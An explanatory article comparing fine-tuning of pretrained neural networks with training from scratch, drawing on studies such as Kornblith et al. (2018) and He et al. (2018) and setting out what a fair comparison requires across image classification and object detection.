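# Fine-tuning a pretrained network versus training from scratch in vision and language

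## What is compared when a network is fine-tuned rather than trained from scratch?

Fine-tuning and training from scratch are two ways to train a neural network for a task, such as telling cats from trucks in photographs or sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Training from scratch starts with random numbers inside the network and uses only examples of that task. Fine-tuning starts with a network already trained on a large general dataset, a stage called pretraining, and continues training it on examples of the task. The general dataset and its task are called the source, and the task of interest and its data are called the target. Transfer is the effect of source training on the target. It is called negative transfer when the fine-tuned model performs worse on the target than one trained from scratch.

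Vision networks have long been pretrained usually on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. In language, pretraining on web text began to replace separate supervised training for each task between 2017 and 2019, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025).

### What training changes

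A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The final layer, called the output layer, gives a score for each possible answer. The architecture is the number, shape and arrangement of the layers, and the weights store what the network learns.

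Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network is. In classification, the usual loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer. This loss is close to zero when the network is confident in the correct answer and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Each step is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss L, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. A step normally uses a small random batch of examples, and one pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

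The initialisation is the choice of weights from which gradient descent starts. If the weights all start at zero, the units in a layer compute the same thing, receive the same correction and never become different from one another. Birchfield (2026) trained a small network on a two-class puzzle from zeros and from small random weights in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook that, according to its preface, was largely written by an AI model. The network stayed at 50.0% accuracy, which is chance, when it started from zeros, and reached 100% when it started from random weights. Training "from scratch" therefore means starting from small random weights. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights instead, and gradient descent works the same way from either initialisation.

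The starting point matters most when examples are few, because of overfitting. A network with many weights can fit a small training set perfectly, noise included, and still do badly on new data. In an example from Birchfield, a network trained on 12 noisy pictures of plus signs and circles classified all 12 correctly but only 72.7% of 150 held-out pictures. Its loss on the held-out pictures fell until epoch 277 and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Plested and Gedeon (2022), in *Deep transfer learning for image classification*, explain that training minimises the average loss on the available examples, which can be a poor estimate of the loss on all possible data when examples are few. They treat pretraining as a constraint on the weights. A network that starts from well-trained weights and makes comparatively few updates on the target data is less able to fit the quirks of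 a small dataset.

### Two routes and a halfway house

When training a network from scratch, an engineer picks an architecture, initializes its weights randomly, trains it on the target examples, and measures its performance on test examples not used in training.

Fine-tuning takes more steps than training from scratch. The engineer first trains a network on the source data or downloads one that is already trained. The engineer then removes the output layer, because its outputs represent source labels, such as ImageNet's classes, that the target task doesn't use. A new output layer with random weights and one output per target category replaces it. The textbook chapter *Fine-Tuning* describes the next step as training the network on the target data, with the new layer learning from scratch and the other layers adjusting from their pretrained weights. The pretrained layers often get a small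 learning rate so that a few target examples don't overwrite what they learned from the source data.

A third option, using frozen features, takes less compute because it keeps the pretrained layers' weights fixed and trains only a new classifier on their outputs. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the whole model as Classify_ω(Encode_θ(x)), where x is the input, θ holds the weights of the main network and ω holds those of the classifier on top. In training from scratch, θ and ω both start random and both are trained. In fine-tuning, θ comes from the pretrained network, ω starts random, and both are trained. With frozen features, θ also comes from the pretrained network, but only ω is trained.

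Frozen features are therefore a useful third arm in an experiment because they show how much the pretrained layers supply before any adjustment, but they do not replace the fine-tuned arm. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a research practicum, warns students that a result with frozen features does not establish how a fine-tuned model would behave, and asks them to state which of the two they ran.

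Pretraining is mainly either supervised or self-supervised. Supervised pretraining uses source data that people have labelled, such as ImageNet. *Foundations of Large Language Models* gives the example of training a network to tell positive from negative sentences, then replacing its output layer and adapting it to tell subjective from objective ones. Larger models need more labels, and labels cost money. Self-supervised pretraining avoids this by making the task out of unlabelled data, for example by hiding some of the words in a text and training the network to predict them from the rest. Most current language models start this way. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) reports that a short period of pretraining on the task's own data, rather than on a separate dataset, can also help.

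### An example with thirty images

Birchfield also ran all three arms on a problem small enough to follow in full. The target task was to tell cats from trucks, with 15 training photographs of each. The source task was to tell airplanes from automobiles, with 300 of each, so the source network's training included no cats or trucks. Each arm ran with 8 random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run.

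| Arm | Main network starts from | What trains on the 30 images | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | random weights | everything | 63.6% | 6.8 points |
| Frozen features | airplane and automobile weights | new classifier only | 69.5% | 1.0 points |
| Fine-tuned | airplane and automobile weights | everything | 76.7% | 1.2 points |

Guessing would score 50%, so fine-tuning roughly doubled the margin over chance, from 13.6 points to 26.7. With 8 runs, the from-scratch average has a standard error of about 2.4 points (6.8 divided by the square root of 8). The fine-tuned lead of 13.1 points is more than five times that, so it is unlikely to be luck. The frozen lead of 5.9 points is less certain.

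The transfer arms also look much steadier from run to run, partly because of the experimental design. Birchfield pretrained the source network once and reused it for every seed, so the small spreads exclude any random variation from source training. In the from-scratch arm, the training of the whole network varies with the seed.

The fine-tuned network used a learning rate about 30 times smaller for the pretrained layers than for the new classifier. Birchfield says this is because larger steps would overfit the 30 images and discard what the network had learned from the 600 source images. That is plausible, but Birchfield leaves testing it as an exercise for the reader in the book.

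A further run used ResNet-18, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, in place of the small source network. With its layers frozen and the same 30 target images, accuracy rose to 98.1%. The size of the source dataset may not be the only reason for the increase, since the architecture also changed and, as Birchfield points out, ImageNet already contains cats and several kinds of vehicle.

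### Four gains that need separate measurement

"Pretraining helps" can mean at least four things. The fine-tuned model may be more accurate on the target task. It may need fewer target examples to reach a given accuracy, or less training time on the target task. Or it may be more robust to distribution shift, when the data it is used on differ from the data it was tuned on.

A graph of accuracy against the number of target examples, with one curve for the fine-tuned network and one for the network trained from scratch, shows both the accuracy gained and the data saved by fine-tuning. The accuracy gain is the vertical distance between the curves, and the data saved is the horizontal distance. A large accuracy gain may equal only a few hundred extra examples where the from-scratch curve is steep, but a gain of a single point may equal many thousands where that curve has flattened.

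Fine-tuning can shorten training even when it barely improves final accuracy. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained an image network called Inception v4 to tell aircraft models apart. It scored 89.0% when fine-tuned from ImageNet and 88.8% when trained from scratch, but fine-tuning reached that level in about a tenth of the training steps. Across their 12 datasets, fine-tuning was on average 17 times faster, measured by the steps needed to reach 90% of the best odds of a correct answer. On aircraft, the benefit of pretraining is therefore large if the two runs are compared early in training and negligible for most purposes if they are compared at the end. Newer benchmarks separate early progress from final score, as *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) does for brain recordings at six sizes of target dataset.

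Accuracy on familiar data is also a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar data. In another of Birchfield's demonstrations, a network learned to tell cats from cars using a training set in which Birchfield had added a small white square to the corner of every car picture. On test pictures with the square, it scored 98.0%, while a network trained on clean pictures scored 83.5%. Without the square, the first network scored 63.0% and the second 86.5%. Neither network was pretrained, so this is not evidence for or against fine-tuning, but it shows that the ranking of two models can reverse when the test data change. Robustness therefore needs to be tested separately.

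### What a fair comparison needs

The fine-tuned network and the one trained from scratch should have the same architecture. *Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection* (2026) reports 84.15% for a network trained from scratch and 95.90% for a fine-tuned one, a gap of 11.75 points. The two systems also differed in network, training schedule and image preprocessing, and the paper acknowledges that the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) reports results for the same network trained both ways on cell images, with a longer schedule for the random start and each run repeated with three seeds. Accuracy was 87.99% from scratch and 91.35% with pretraining. This gap is smaller, and the task is different, but readers can reasonably attribute it to pretraining.

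Fine-tuning and training from scratch need separate settings, because what works best for one is often wrong for the other. Kornblith and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 for fine-tuning but from 0.001 to 1.0 for training from scratch, after finding that the latter generally did best with higher rates and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights). *EMG-FM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on electrical signals from muscles, uses one learning rate for both because it is meant to provide a standard protocol rather than find each model's best score. If that rate suits fine-tuning better, the comparison will overstate the benefit of pretraining.

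Tuning can change a baseline's score. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a comparison of language-model architectures, trained every configuration at its two or three best learning rates. Its ordinary 8-billion-parameter baseline then scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia had reported for a baseline with the same data and budget. Remedies for overfitting also count as tuning, and a network trained from scratch without them is a weak baseline. In Birchfield's 12-picture experiment, adding flipped and rotated copies of the training pictures raised held-out accuracy from 72.7% to 95.3% without pretraining, though this was a toy problem and the same remedy did far less on real photographs.

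Both networks should train until they stop improving. A randomly initialised network has to learn edges and textures that a pretrained one already has, so equal schedules favour the pretrained network. Object detectors trained from scratch, for instance, need much longer schedules. In *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?*, Shahriar (2026) compared a pretrained network with the same network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The pretrained network led by 14.90 points when both had up to 20 epochs. A fresh from-scratch run with up to 100 epochs cut that lead by about a third, to 10.10 points, but took about five times as long. It is unknown whether a better learning rate would have narrowed the gap further, because Shahriar used one training recipe throughout and one seed per setting.

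The comparison also depends on whether the source training is counted. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) points out that studies of the target task often ignore it, and counts the data each network processed in the paper's own experiments on COCO, a dataset of about 118,000 training images for finding objects in pictures. Pretraining went through ImageNet's 1.28 million images about 100 times, for a total of 128 million, and fine-tuning on COCO added about 3 million. The network trained from scratch made three times as many passes over COCO but processed fewer than 9 million images in all. COCO's images are much larger, however, so the totals in pixels are nearly equal, at roughly 9.5 trillion for the pretrained network and 9.1 trillion for the other. Someone who downloads a public model can reasonably leave out the source training, as long as the comparison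 says so, but a laboratory that must pretrain its own network should count it.

Finally, the pretraining data must not contain the target's test examples. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched large pretraining collections for images from standard benchmarks and found some from every benchmark they examined. Identical copies usually made up less than 3% of a benchmark, and near-identical ones as much as 7%. The overlap generally inflated scores, though it sometimes lowered them where the labels disagreed. However, *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) compared ten target datasets with ImageNet-21K, the larger 14-million-image version of ImageNet, and found no shared test images for eight of them. The most overlap was in a set of pet photographs, where 25 of the 3,669 test images were shared, which could shift accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

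Shared categories are harder to rule out than shared images, and may matter more. After the long schedule, Shahriar's largest remaining gap was 17.54 points on Tiny ImageNet, which is derived from ImageNet and uses its categories. The pretrained network had already trained on those categories with ImageNet's labels, so the gap reflects extra training on much the same task as well as transfer to a new one.

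## How much does ImageNet pretraining improve image classification?

Pretraining on ImageNet adds between almost nothing and about 20 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the target task, when both methods are well tuned. The best evidence comes from a 2018 study by Kornblith and colleagues, who trained the same networks with and without pretraining and searched for good settings for each. Researchers had by then been reusing ImageNet networks for about five years, but the experiments that first persuaded them to do so did not measure this gain.

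### How the practice began

In 2012 a deep convolutional network, whose layers slide small filters across an image, won the annual ImageNet recognition contest. It was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, far more than were available for most vision tasks, and researchers soon asked whether its layers would be useful for other tasks.

*DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013) trained a new copy of that network, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to the outputs of one of its last layers. The main test was Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, with 30 training images per category. The frozen features reached 86.9% accuracy, against 84.3% for the best earlier system, which combined five kinds of hand-designed feature. A two-layer convolutional network trained without ImageNet had reached 65.5%, but it was also much shallower than the pretrained network, so the gap between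 the two can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, did much the same with another ImageNet network and a wider set of tasks. On Oxford Flowers, which has 102 kinds of flower, their frozen features scored 86.8%, against 80.7% for the best earlier method they list. The lead depended on adding cropped and rotated copies of the training pictures, without which the score was 74.7%.

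An early use of fine-tuning was in object detection, the task of finding and naming each object in a picture. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of one ImageNet network on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark. Fine-tuning raised average precision, the usual detection score from 0 to 100, by 8.0 points to 54.2. A leading detector built on hand-designed features scored 33.7.

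These results changed the field's habits because the pretrained networks beat systems that specialists had refined for years. However, none of the three comparisons included the same deep network trained from scratch on the target data, so they did not measure how much pretraining itself helped. Donahue and colleagues reasonably expected such a network to overfit badly on small datasets.

### Sixteen networks on twelve datasets

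Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 convolutional networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 target datasets with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on each network's frozen features, fine-tuned the network, and trained the same architecture from scratch. Fine-tuning and training from scratch both ran for 20,000 steps, with settings chosen on held-out images.

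Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 pairs of network and dataset, though the margin varied widely. The table gives the scores for Inception v4, which had the highest fine-tuned score on nine of the 12 datasets.

| Target dataset | Training images | From scratch | Frozen features | Fine-tuned | Gain over scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (dishes) | 75,750 | 86.7 | 75.8 | 90.0 | 3.3 |
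| CIFAR-10 (10 broad categories) | 50,000 | 96.05 | 92.9 | 97.93 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 50,000 | 81.0 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 6.5 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 47,386 | 75.9 | 61.4 | 78.4 | 2.5 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 19,850 | 55.0 | 63.9 | 66.4 | 11.4 |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 8,144 | 92.7 | 64.2 | 93.3 | 0.6 |
| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 6,667 | 88.8 | 59.9 | 89.0 | 0.2 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 (everyday objects) | 5,011 | 70.9 | 84.9 | 87.4 | 16.5 |
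| Describable Textures | 3,760 | 66.8 | 74.6 | 78.1 | 11.3 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (breeds) | 3,680 | 81.2 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 12.5 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 3,060 | 75.4 | 93.65 | 94.9 | 19.5 |
| Oxford Flowers (flower species) | 2,040 | 93.9 | 93.0 | 98.45 | 4.6 |

All scores are percentages. They are accuracies except for PASCAL VOC, where the score is a mean average precision.

The average gain in the last column is 7.6 points, but gains in points are hard to compare when the starting accuracies differ so much. A gain of 4.6 points on Flowers removed about three quarters of the mistakes, while a gain of 11.4 points on SUN397 removed only about a quarter. Kornblith and colleagues therefore averaged the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy and the odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. Pretraining multiplied the odds by about 4 on Flowers and about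 1.6 on SUN397.

Fine-tuning also beat frozen features in 179 of the 192 pairs. Ten of the 13 exceptions were on Caltech-101, where a frozen network had the highest score, 95.1%. Pretrained features may need little adjustment when the target dataset closely resembles ImageNet.

Test images that also appear in ImageNet don't explain the result on CIFAR-10. Kornblith and colleagues found that 137 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had duplicates in ImageNet, and removing the duplicates changed the best network's accuracy only from 98.04% to 98.02%.

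### Why cars and aircraft gained so little

The gain from pretraining almost disappears on Stanford Cars and FGVC Aircraft. On Aircraft, the difference is about seven of the 3,333 test images. Training from scratch did better in only three pairs, all of them on Aircraft.

Kornblith and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet's labels. ImageNet has more car photographs than Stanford Cars (12,455 against 8,144), but it sorts them into 10 broad classes, such as sports car. Stanford Cars has 196 classes, separated by make, model and year. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without learning details such as the shape of a headlight.

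The frozen scores support this account. On both datasets, frozen Inception v4 features scored nearly 30 points below the same network trained from scratch, so they evidently lacked much of the detail the task needed. In the appendix, Kornblith and colleagues also tested frozen features taken at different points during ImageNet training. On Aircraft, features from early in training did much better than features from the end, perhaps because longer training on ImageNet's labels discarded detail that separates one airliner from another.

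But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining quadrupled the odds on Flowers even though ImageNet also covers flower species poorly. One difference is that Flowers has 20 training images per class, compared with about 42 for Cars and 67 for Aircraft. ImageNet has 59 bird classes and around 45 food classes, yet Birdsnap and Food-101, which each have more than 47,000 training images, gained only 2.5 and 3.3 points. Pretraining seems to help most when ImageNet's categories resemble the target's and the target has few examples, with a smaller or less certain gain when only one of these is true.

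The gain from pretraining also depends on the network. On Aircraft, pretraining made almost no difference for Inception v4, the best network in the study, but it improved ResNet-50, a common and somewhat weaker network, by 7.0 points. Averaged over all 16 networks, the gain was 2.8 points on Aircraft and 1.8 on Cars.

Plested and Gedeon argue in their survey that many disappointing results come from using fine-tuning settings designed for large, similar targets on small, dissimilar ones. Kornblith and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each dataset, which answers much of this criticism. But they always started from the full set of ImageNet weights, and using pretrained weights only in the earlier layers might have worked better on aircraft.

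### How quickly the gain fades, and what remains

Kornblith and colleagues repeated the comparison on subsets of each dataset to see how the advantage of pretraining changes with the amount of data. With very few images, between 47 and 800 in total, frozen features did as well as fine-tuning or better. As the subsets grew, fine-tuning did better than frozen features, and on the fine-grained datasets training from scratch began to catch up with both. On Aircraft, training from scratch matched fine-tuning at 1,600 images, or 16 per class.

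That figure is lower than an engineer should expect in practice. Kornblith and colleagues chose the settings for these small subsets using a large held-out set, which someone with only 1,600 labelled images wouldn't have. They also trained the from-scratch networks for much longer, at least 78,125 steps on smaller batches, after finding that those networks always benefited from more time.

Pretraining's most consistent benefit was faster training. Fine-tuning averaged 1,151 steps, compared with 19,531 for training from scratch, which is the 17-fold speed-up mentioned earlier.

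### Better ImageNet networks usually transfer better

Engineers commonly choose a pretrained network by its ImageNet score. Kornblith and colleagues tested whether this works by comparing each of the 16 networks' ImageNet accuracy with its average accuracy on the 12 target datasets, both expressed as log odds. The correlation was 0.99 for frozen features and 0.96 for fine-tuning, where 1 would mean that the networks lie exactly on a straight line.

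Some of this comes from the architecture rather than the pretrained weights. When the same networks were trained from scratch, their ImageNet accuracy still correlated with their accuracy on the target datasets, at 0.55 overall and 0.86 on the five datasets with more than 10,000 images. On the seven smaller datasets, the correlation was 0.29, too weak to distinguish from chance. So architectures that do well on ImageNet tend to do well on other large image datasets even without pretrained weights.

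The 0.99 also has a condition attached. Kornblith and colleagues got it by retraining all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same settings. When they used the versions that anyone could download, the correlation for frozen features fell to 0.37, which was not statistically significant. They traced the difference to four settings that some of the public versions used:

- label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct class;
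- dropout, which switches off random units during training;
- an auxiliary head, an extra classifier attached partway through the network;
- the absence of a learned scale factor in batch normalisation, a step that keeps each layer's outputs in a standard range.

The first two are regularisers, techniques for reducing overfitting, and the auxiliary head may act as one. Together, the four settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but their effect on frozen features was about as large as the difference between the best and worst networks in the study.

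A regulariser that helps on ImageNet, or at least does no harm there, can make the features worse for other tasks, probably because ImageNet accuracy depends only on separating ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The regulariser can keep those classes well apart while blurring the differences among images within a class, and a new task may depend on those differences. The experiments don't establish this explanation, but they do rule out a simpler one, that the regularised networks had trained for too long. On most datasets, the best unregularised network beat the regularised one at every point in its training.

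Fine-tuning undid most of the damage, presumably because it can change the layers that produce the features. Engineers should therefore check how a network was trained before freezing it, but can rely more on its ImageNet score if they plan to fine-tune it.

### Larger sources and a new architecture

The next advances came from pretraining on more images. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) trained the same very large convolutional network separately on standard ImageNet, the 14-million-image ImageNet-21k, and JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images. Moving from standard ImageNet to ImageNet-21k raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 86.2% to 92.2% and on Flowers from 89.9% to 99.3%. On Pets, where standard ImageNet already includes most of the breeds, accuracy rose by only half a point.

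Pretrained on the largest source dataset, the Big Transfer network reached 97.0% on CIFAR-10 from 100 labelled images, 10 per class. Inception v4 had scored 96.05% when trained from scratch on all 50,000. The Big Transfer network is more than 20 times as large, so its size may explain part of the difference, and Kolesnikov and colleagues did not train it from scratch on the small target datasets for comparison. Still, it is hard to imagine any network getting close to 97% from 100 images alone.

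ImageNet is the only target on which Big Transfer comes close to comparing pretraining with training from scratch. The model trained only on ImageNet scored 81.3% there, while the same architecture scored 85.4% after pretraining on ImageNet-21k and 87.5% after pretraining on JFT-300M. The extra source data thus added 4 to 6 points even with 1.28 million target images, which is more than Inception v4 gained on Food-101 or Birdsnap with far fewer. A small network would not have shown this result, since the smallest one in the study did worse after pretraining on JFT-300M than on ImageNet-21k.

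A year later, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into small squares, usually 16 pixels on a side, and processes them as a language model processes words. It has to learn from data nearly all of the facts about images that are built into a convolutional network, for instance that nearby pixels belong together and that an object stays the same when it moves across the frame.

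Vision Transformers were unusually dependent on pretraining. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, they scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on JFT-300M, they outperformed those networks, and the largest reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet and 94.55% on CIFAR-100. How much pretraining helps therefore depends partly on the architecture, and a gain measured on a convolutional network will tend to understate the gain for a transformer. Later training recipes made transformers much more competitive without JFT-300M, though later researchers have noted that this took substantial effort.

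In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried pretraining without labels, by hiding some of the squares in each image and training the network to predict them. One of their smaller models then reached 79.9% on ImageNet, 2 points better than training from scratch but 4 points worse than pretraining with labels.

### What frozen features can do now

By 2025 that disadvantage had mostly disappeared. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 7 billion weights on a very large collection of images without labels. Broadly, models of this family learn to represent different crops of the same photograph in the same way. With every layer frozen and only a linear classifier trained on top, DINOv3 scored 88.4% on ImageNet, while the best models pretrained on captioned images scored 89.3% and 89.1% in the same test. On iNaturalist 2021, a large and difficult set of plant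 and animal species, DINOv3 scored 89.8% and the best of those models scored 87.0%.

The ImageNet score slightly overstates the model's performance because the pretraining collection included ImageNet's training images, though not their labels. The smaller targets are more informative. The DINOv3 tests include 11 of the 12 targets from the 2018 study, and for four of them the table compares DINOv3 with the best 2018 score by any network in each arm.

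| Target | Best from scratch, 2018 | Best frozen, 2018 | Best fine-tuned, 2018 | DINOv3 frozen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 92.7 | 67.9 | 93.3 | 95.0 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 88.8 | 63.3 | 89.0 | 88.2 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 83.2 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 93.9 | 94.9 | 98.5 | 99.7 |

The rows for cars and aircraft have changed the most. In 2018, frozen features scored about 25 points below training from scratch on both. DINOv3's frozen features beat the from-scratch score on cars and come within a point of it on aircraft, although its pretraining used no labels for makes of car. This fits the earlier suspicion that ImageNet's coarse labels were the obstacle, but doesn't prove it, because DINOv3 is also about 170 times the size of Inception v4 and was trained on far more images.

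Most users will run a smaller DINOv3 model instead of the 7-billion-weight original. *CanViT* (2026) independently checked five of these smaller models. On a version of the ImageNet test set with corrected labels, its linear classifiers matched or exceeded the accuracies Siméoni and colleagues had published.

These results show how good pretrained features have become, but not how much pretraining adds to accuracy, because no one trained the 7-billion-weight network from scratch on the 8,144 photographs of cars, where it would almost certainly overfit. For someone choosing between the two routes, a comparison with a smaller network trained well from scratch is more useful. The 2018 scores suggest that the smaller network would do nearly as well on cars and aircraft but much worse on pets.

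### Recent comparisons with training from scratch

Recent papers on particular applications often include a baseline network trained from scratch, but it can be too weak to show how much pretraining helps. *Interpretable Image-Level Acne Severity Grading via EfficientNet-B0 Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM* (2026) compares a pretrained network of 5.3 million weights with a from-scratch network of about 390,000, training both for 15 epochs. It takes the from-scratch network's much lower accuracy as confirmation that transfer learning is a practical necessity for the task. That conclusion may be right, but the comparison can't support it, because the from-scratch network is less than a tenth of the size and the training schedule favours the pretrained one.

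Shahriar's comparison, described earlier, is fairer, and the gap on CIFAR-100 was 10.10 points. In the 2018 study, the CIFAR-100 gaps ranged from 4.4 to 8.5 points across all 16 networks. The networks and image sizes differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the use of a single untuned recipe may well explain Shahriar's larger gap.

*Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) reports that ImageNet pretraining improved accuracy on wildlife camera images and reduced the number of training epochs needed, compared with training from scratch. Adding training images with uncertain labels helped the pretrained networks even on relatively easy test images, whereas it helped the from-scratch networks only on harder ones. A second round of pretraining, on wildlife photographs from the Snapshot Serengeti project, made fine-tuning faster still but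 did not improve accuracy further.

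## Does the advantage last when target data and training time are plentiful?

On photographs of aircraft, training from scratch caught up with fine-tuning at about 1,600 images. The best evidence on whether this happens more widely comes from object detection, where He and colleagues found in 2018 that detectors trained from scratch on COCO eventually matched detectors pretrained on ImageNet, and that about 10,000 labelled images were enough. Later experiments mostly support this for pretraining on ImageNet's labels. But some newer pretraining methods give large Vision Transformers an advantage that longer training from scratch has not eliminated.

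### Why object detection became the test case

An object detector shows where each object is by drawing a box around it. Most detectors combine an ordinary image network, called the backbone, which extracts features, with extra layers that propose boxes, adjust them and classify their contents. Engineers usually pretrain the backbone on ImageNet and start the extra layers from random weights.

COCO has 118,000 training images, but each has about seven labelled objects, for a total of nearly 900,000 boxes. With that much labelled data, COCO is a good place to look for the point at which pretraining stops helping.

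Detection also depends on exact location. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. COCO's average precision (AP) averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so loosely placed boxes lower a detector's score. ImageNet's labels contain no locations, so a network can classify a dog correctly without tracking where it is in the image.

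### The 2018 experiment

Kaiming He and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN, a standard detector, with its backbone starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. They kept the settings already used for fine-tuning it and changed only the normalisation and the length of training.

The usual normalisation method, batch normalisation, relies on averages over the current batch of images. Detectors work on such large images that only two fit on each processor, and averages over two images are unreliable. A fine-tuned detector can avoid the problem by reusing the averages from pretraining, but a randomly initialised one cannot. He and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of detector with normalisation methods that work with small batches. They suspect that overlooking this problem had made training from scratch look harder than it is.

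The usual fine-tuning schedule was 180,000 steps, or about 24 passes through COCO. He and colleagues extended it in stages to three times as long, using ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101 as backbones.

| Training steps | ResNet-50, scratch | ResNet-50, pretrained | ResNet-101, scratch | ResNet-101, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
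| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 42.2 |

On the short schedule, pretraining raised AP by about 3.5 points with either backbone. On the longest schedule, the detectors trained from scratch scored slightly higher, but the gap was so small that it is safer to call the result a tie. Extra training barely improved the pretrained detectors, which were already close to their best after 180,000 steps.

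The two approaches also performed about equally in weaker and stronger systems. With VGG-16, an older backbone, the best scores were 35.2 from scratch and 35.6 with pretraining. With a backbone that needs about four times the computation of ResNet-101, they were 50.9 from scratch and 50.3 with pretraining. The larger detector trained from scratch showed no noticeable overfitting.

Training from scratch did comparatively well where location mattered most. At an overlap threshold of 0.75, it led pretraining by 1.0 point with ResNet-50 and 0.8 with ResNet-101. In marking keypoints on human bodies, it tied with pretraining (65.6 against 65.5) on the same short training schedule. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that ImageNet's labels teach a network little about position.

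### Where the tie breaks

Kaiming He and colleagues then shrank the training set. At 35,000 images, the pretrained detector overfitted under the original settings, so they searched for settings that suited it better. They used the same settings for the detector trained from scratch, which favours pretraining in the comparison.

| COCO training images | AP from scratch | AP with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
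| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

Training from scratch falls behind when the training set shrinks to somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images. Even with 10,000 images, the detector trained from scratch took 220,000 steps to reach a score that the pretrained detector reached in 60,000.

Part of the gap at the bottom of the table comes from the choice of settings. When He and colleagues searched separately for settings for the from-scratch detector at 1,000 images, its score rose from 3.5 to 5.4. They did not repeat the search at 3,500 images, so the 6.7-point gap there may also be somewhat too large.

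With 1,000 training images, the from-scratch detector reached the same training loss as the pretrained one, but more slowly. Its problem was overfitting, which more training steps couldn't have fixed. A large network can fit 1,000 pictures in many ways, for example by memorising a patch of background that happens to appear beside a bicycle. The pretrained detector fits the same pictures using features that already worked on more than a million others, so it is more likely to work on new ones.

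By that threshold, 15,000 or so PASCAL VOC images ought to have been enough, but when He and colleagues trained a detector on them from scratch, it reached only 77.6, against 82.7 with pretraining. The detector trained from scratch had taken eight times as many steps, and training it longer did not help. They suspect that VOC has too few objects and categories. Its images average 2.3 labelled objects, or around 35,000 in total. On COCO, 10,000 images contain about 70,000 objects and 3,500 contain about 25,000, so by this count VOC falls in the range where training from scratch stops matching pretraining on COCO.

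However, VOC has 20 categories and COCO has 80, so VOC has more examples per category than the 10,000-image COCO subset. If the suspicion is right, the total number and variety of objects matter more than the number per category. Two datasets aren't enough to establish this, but for someone planning a detector, the number of labelled objects is a better guide than the number of images.

### Counting the source training

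He and colleagues estimate that a detector trained from scratch catches up with a pretrained one after roughly as much computation as ImageNet pretraining and fine-tuning take together, which gives "plentiful" training time a fairly definite meaning. By then it has processed far fewer images than the pretrained detector has over both stages, but about as many pixels. The difference in labelled objects falls in between, with about 150 million for the pretrained detector, most of them in ImageNet, and about 60 million for the one trained from scratch.

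Training from scratch is therefore not wasteful if the network would otherwise have to be pretrained first, as when a laboratory designs a new backbone. If pretrained weights are already available, training from scratch on COCO takes about three times as much training as fine-tuning and gains almost nothing.

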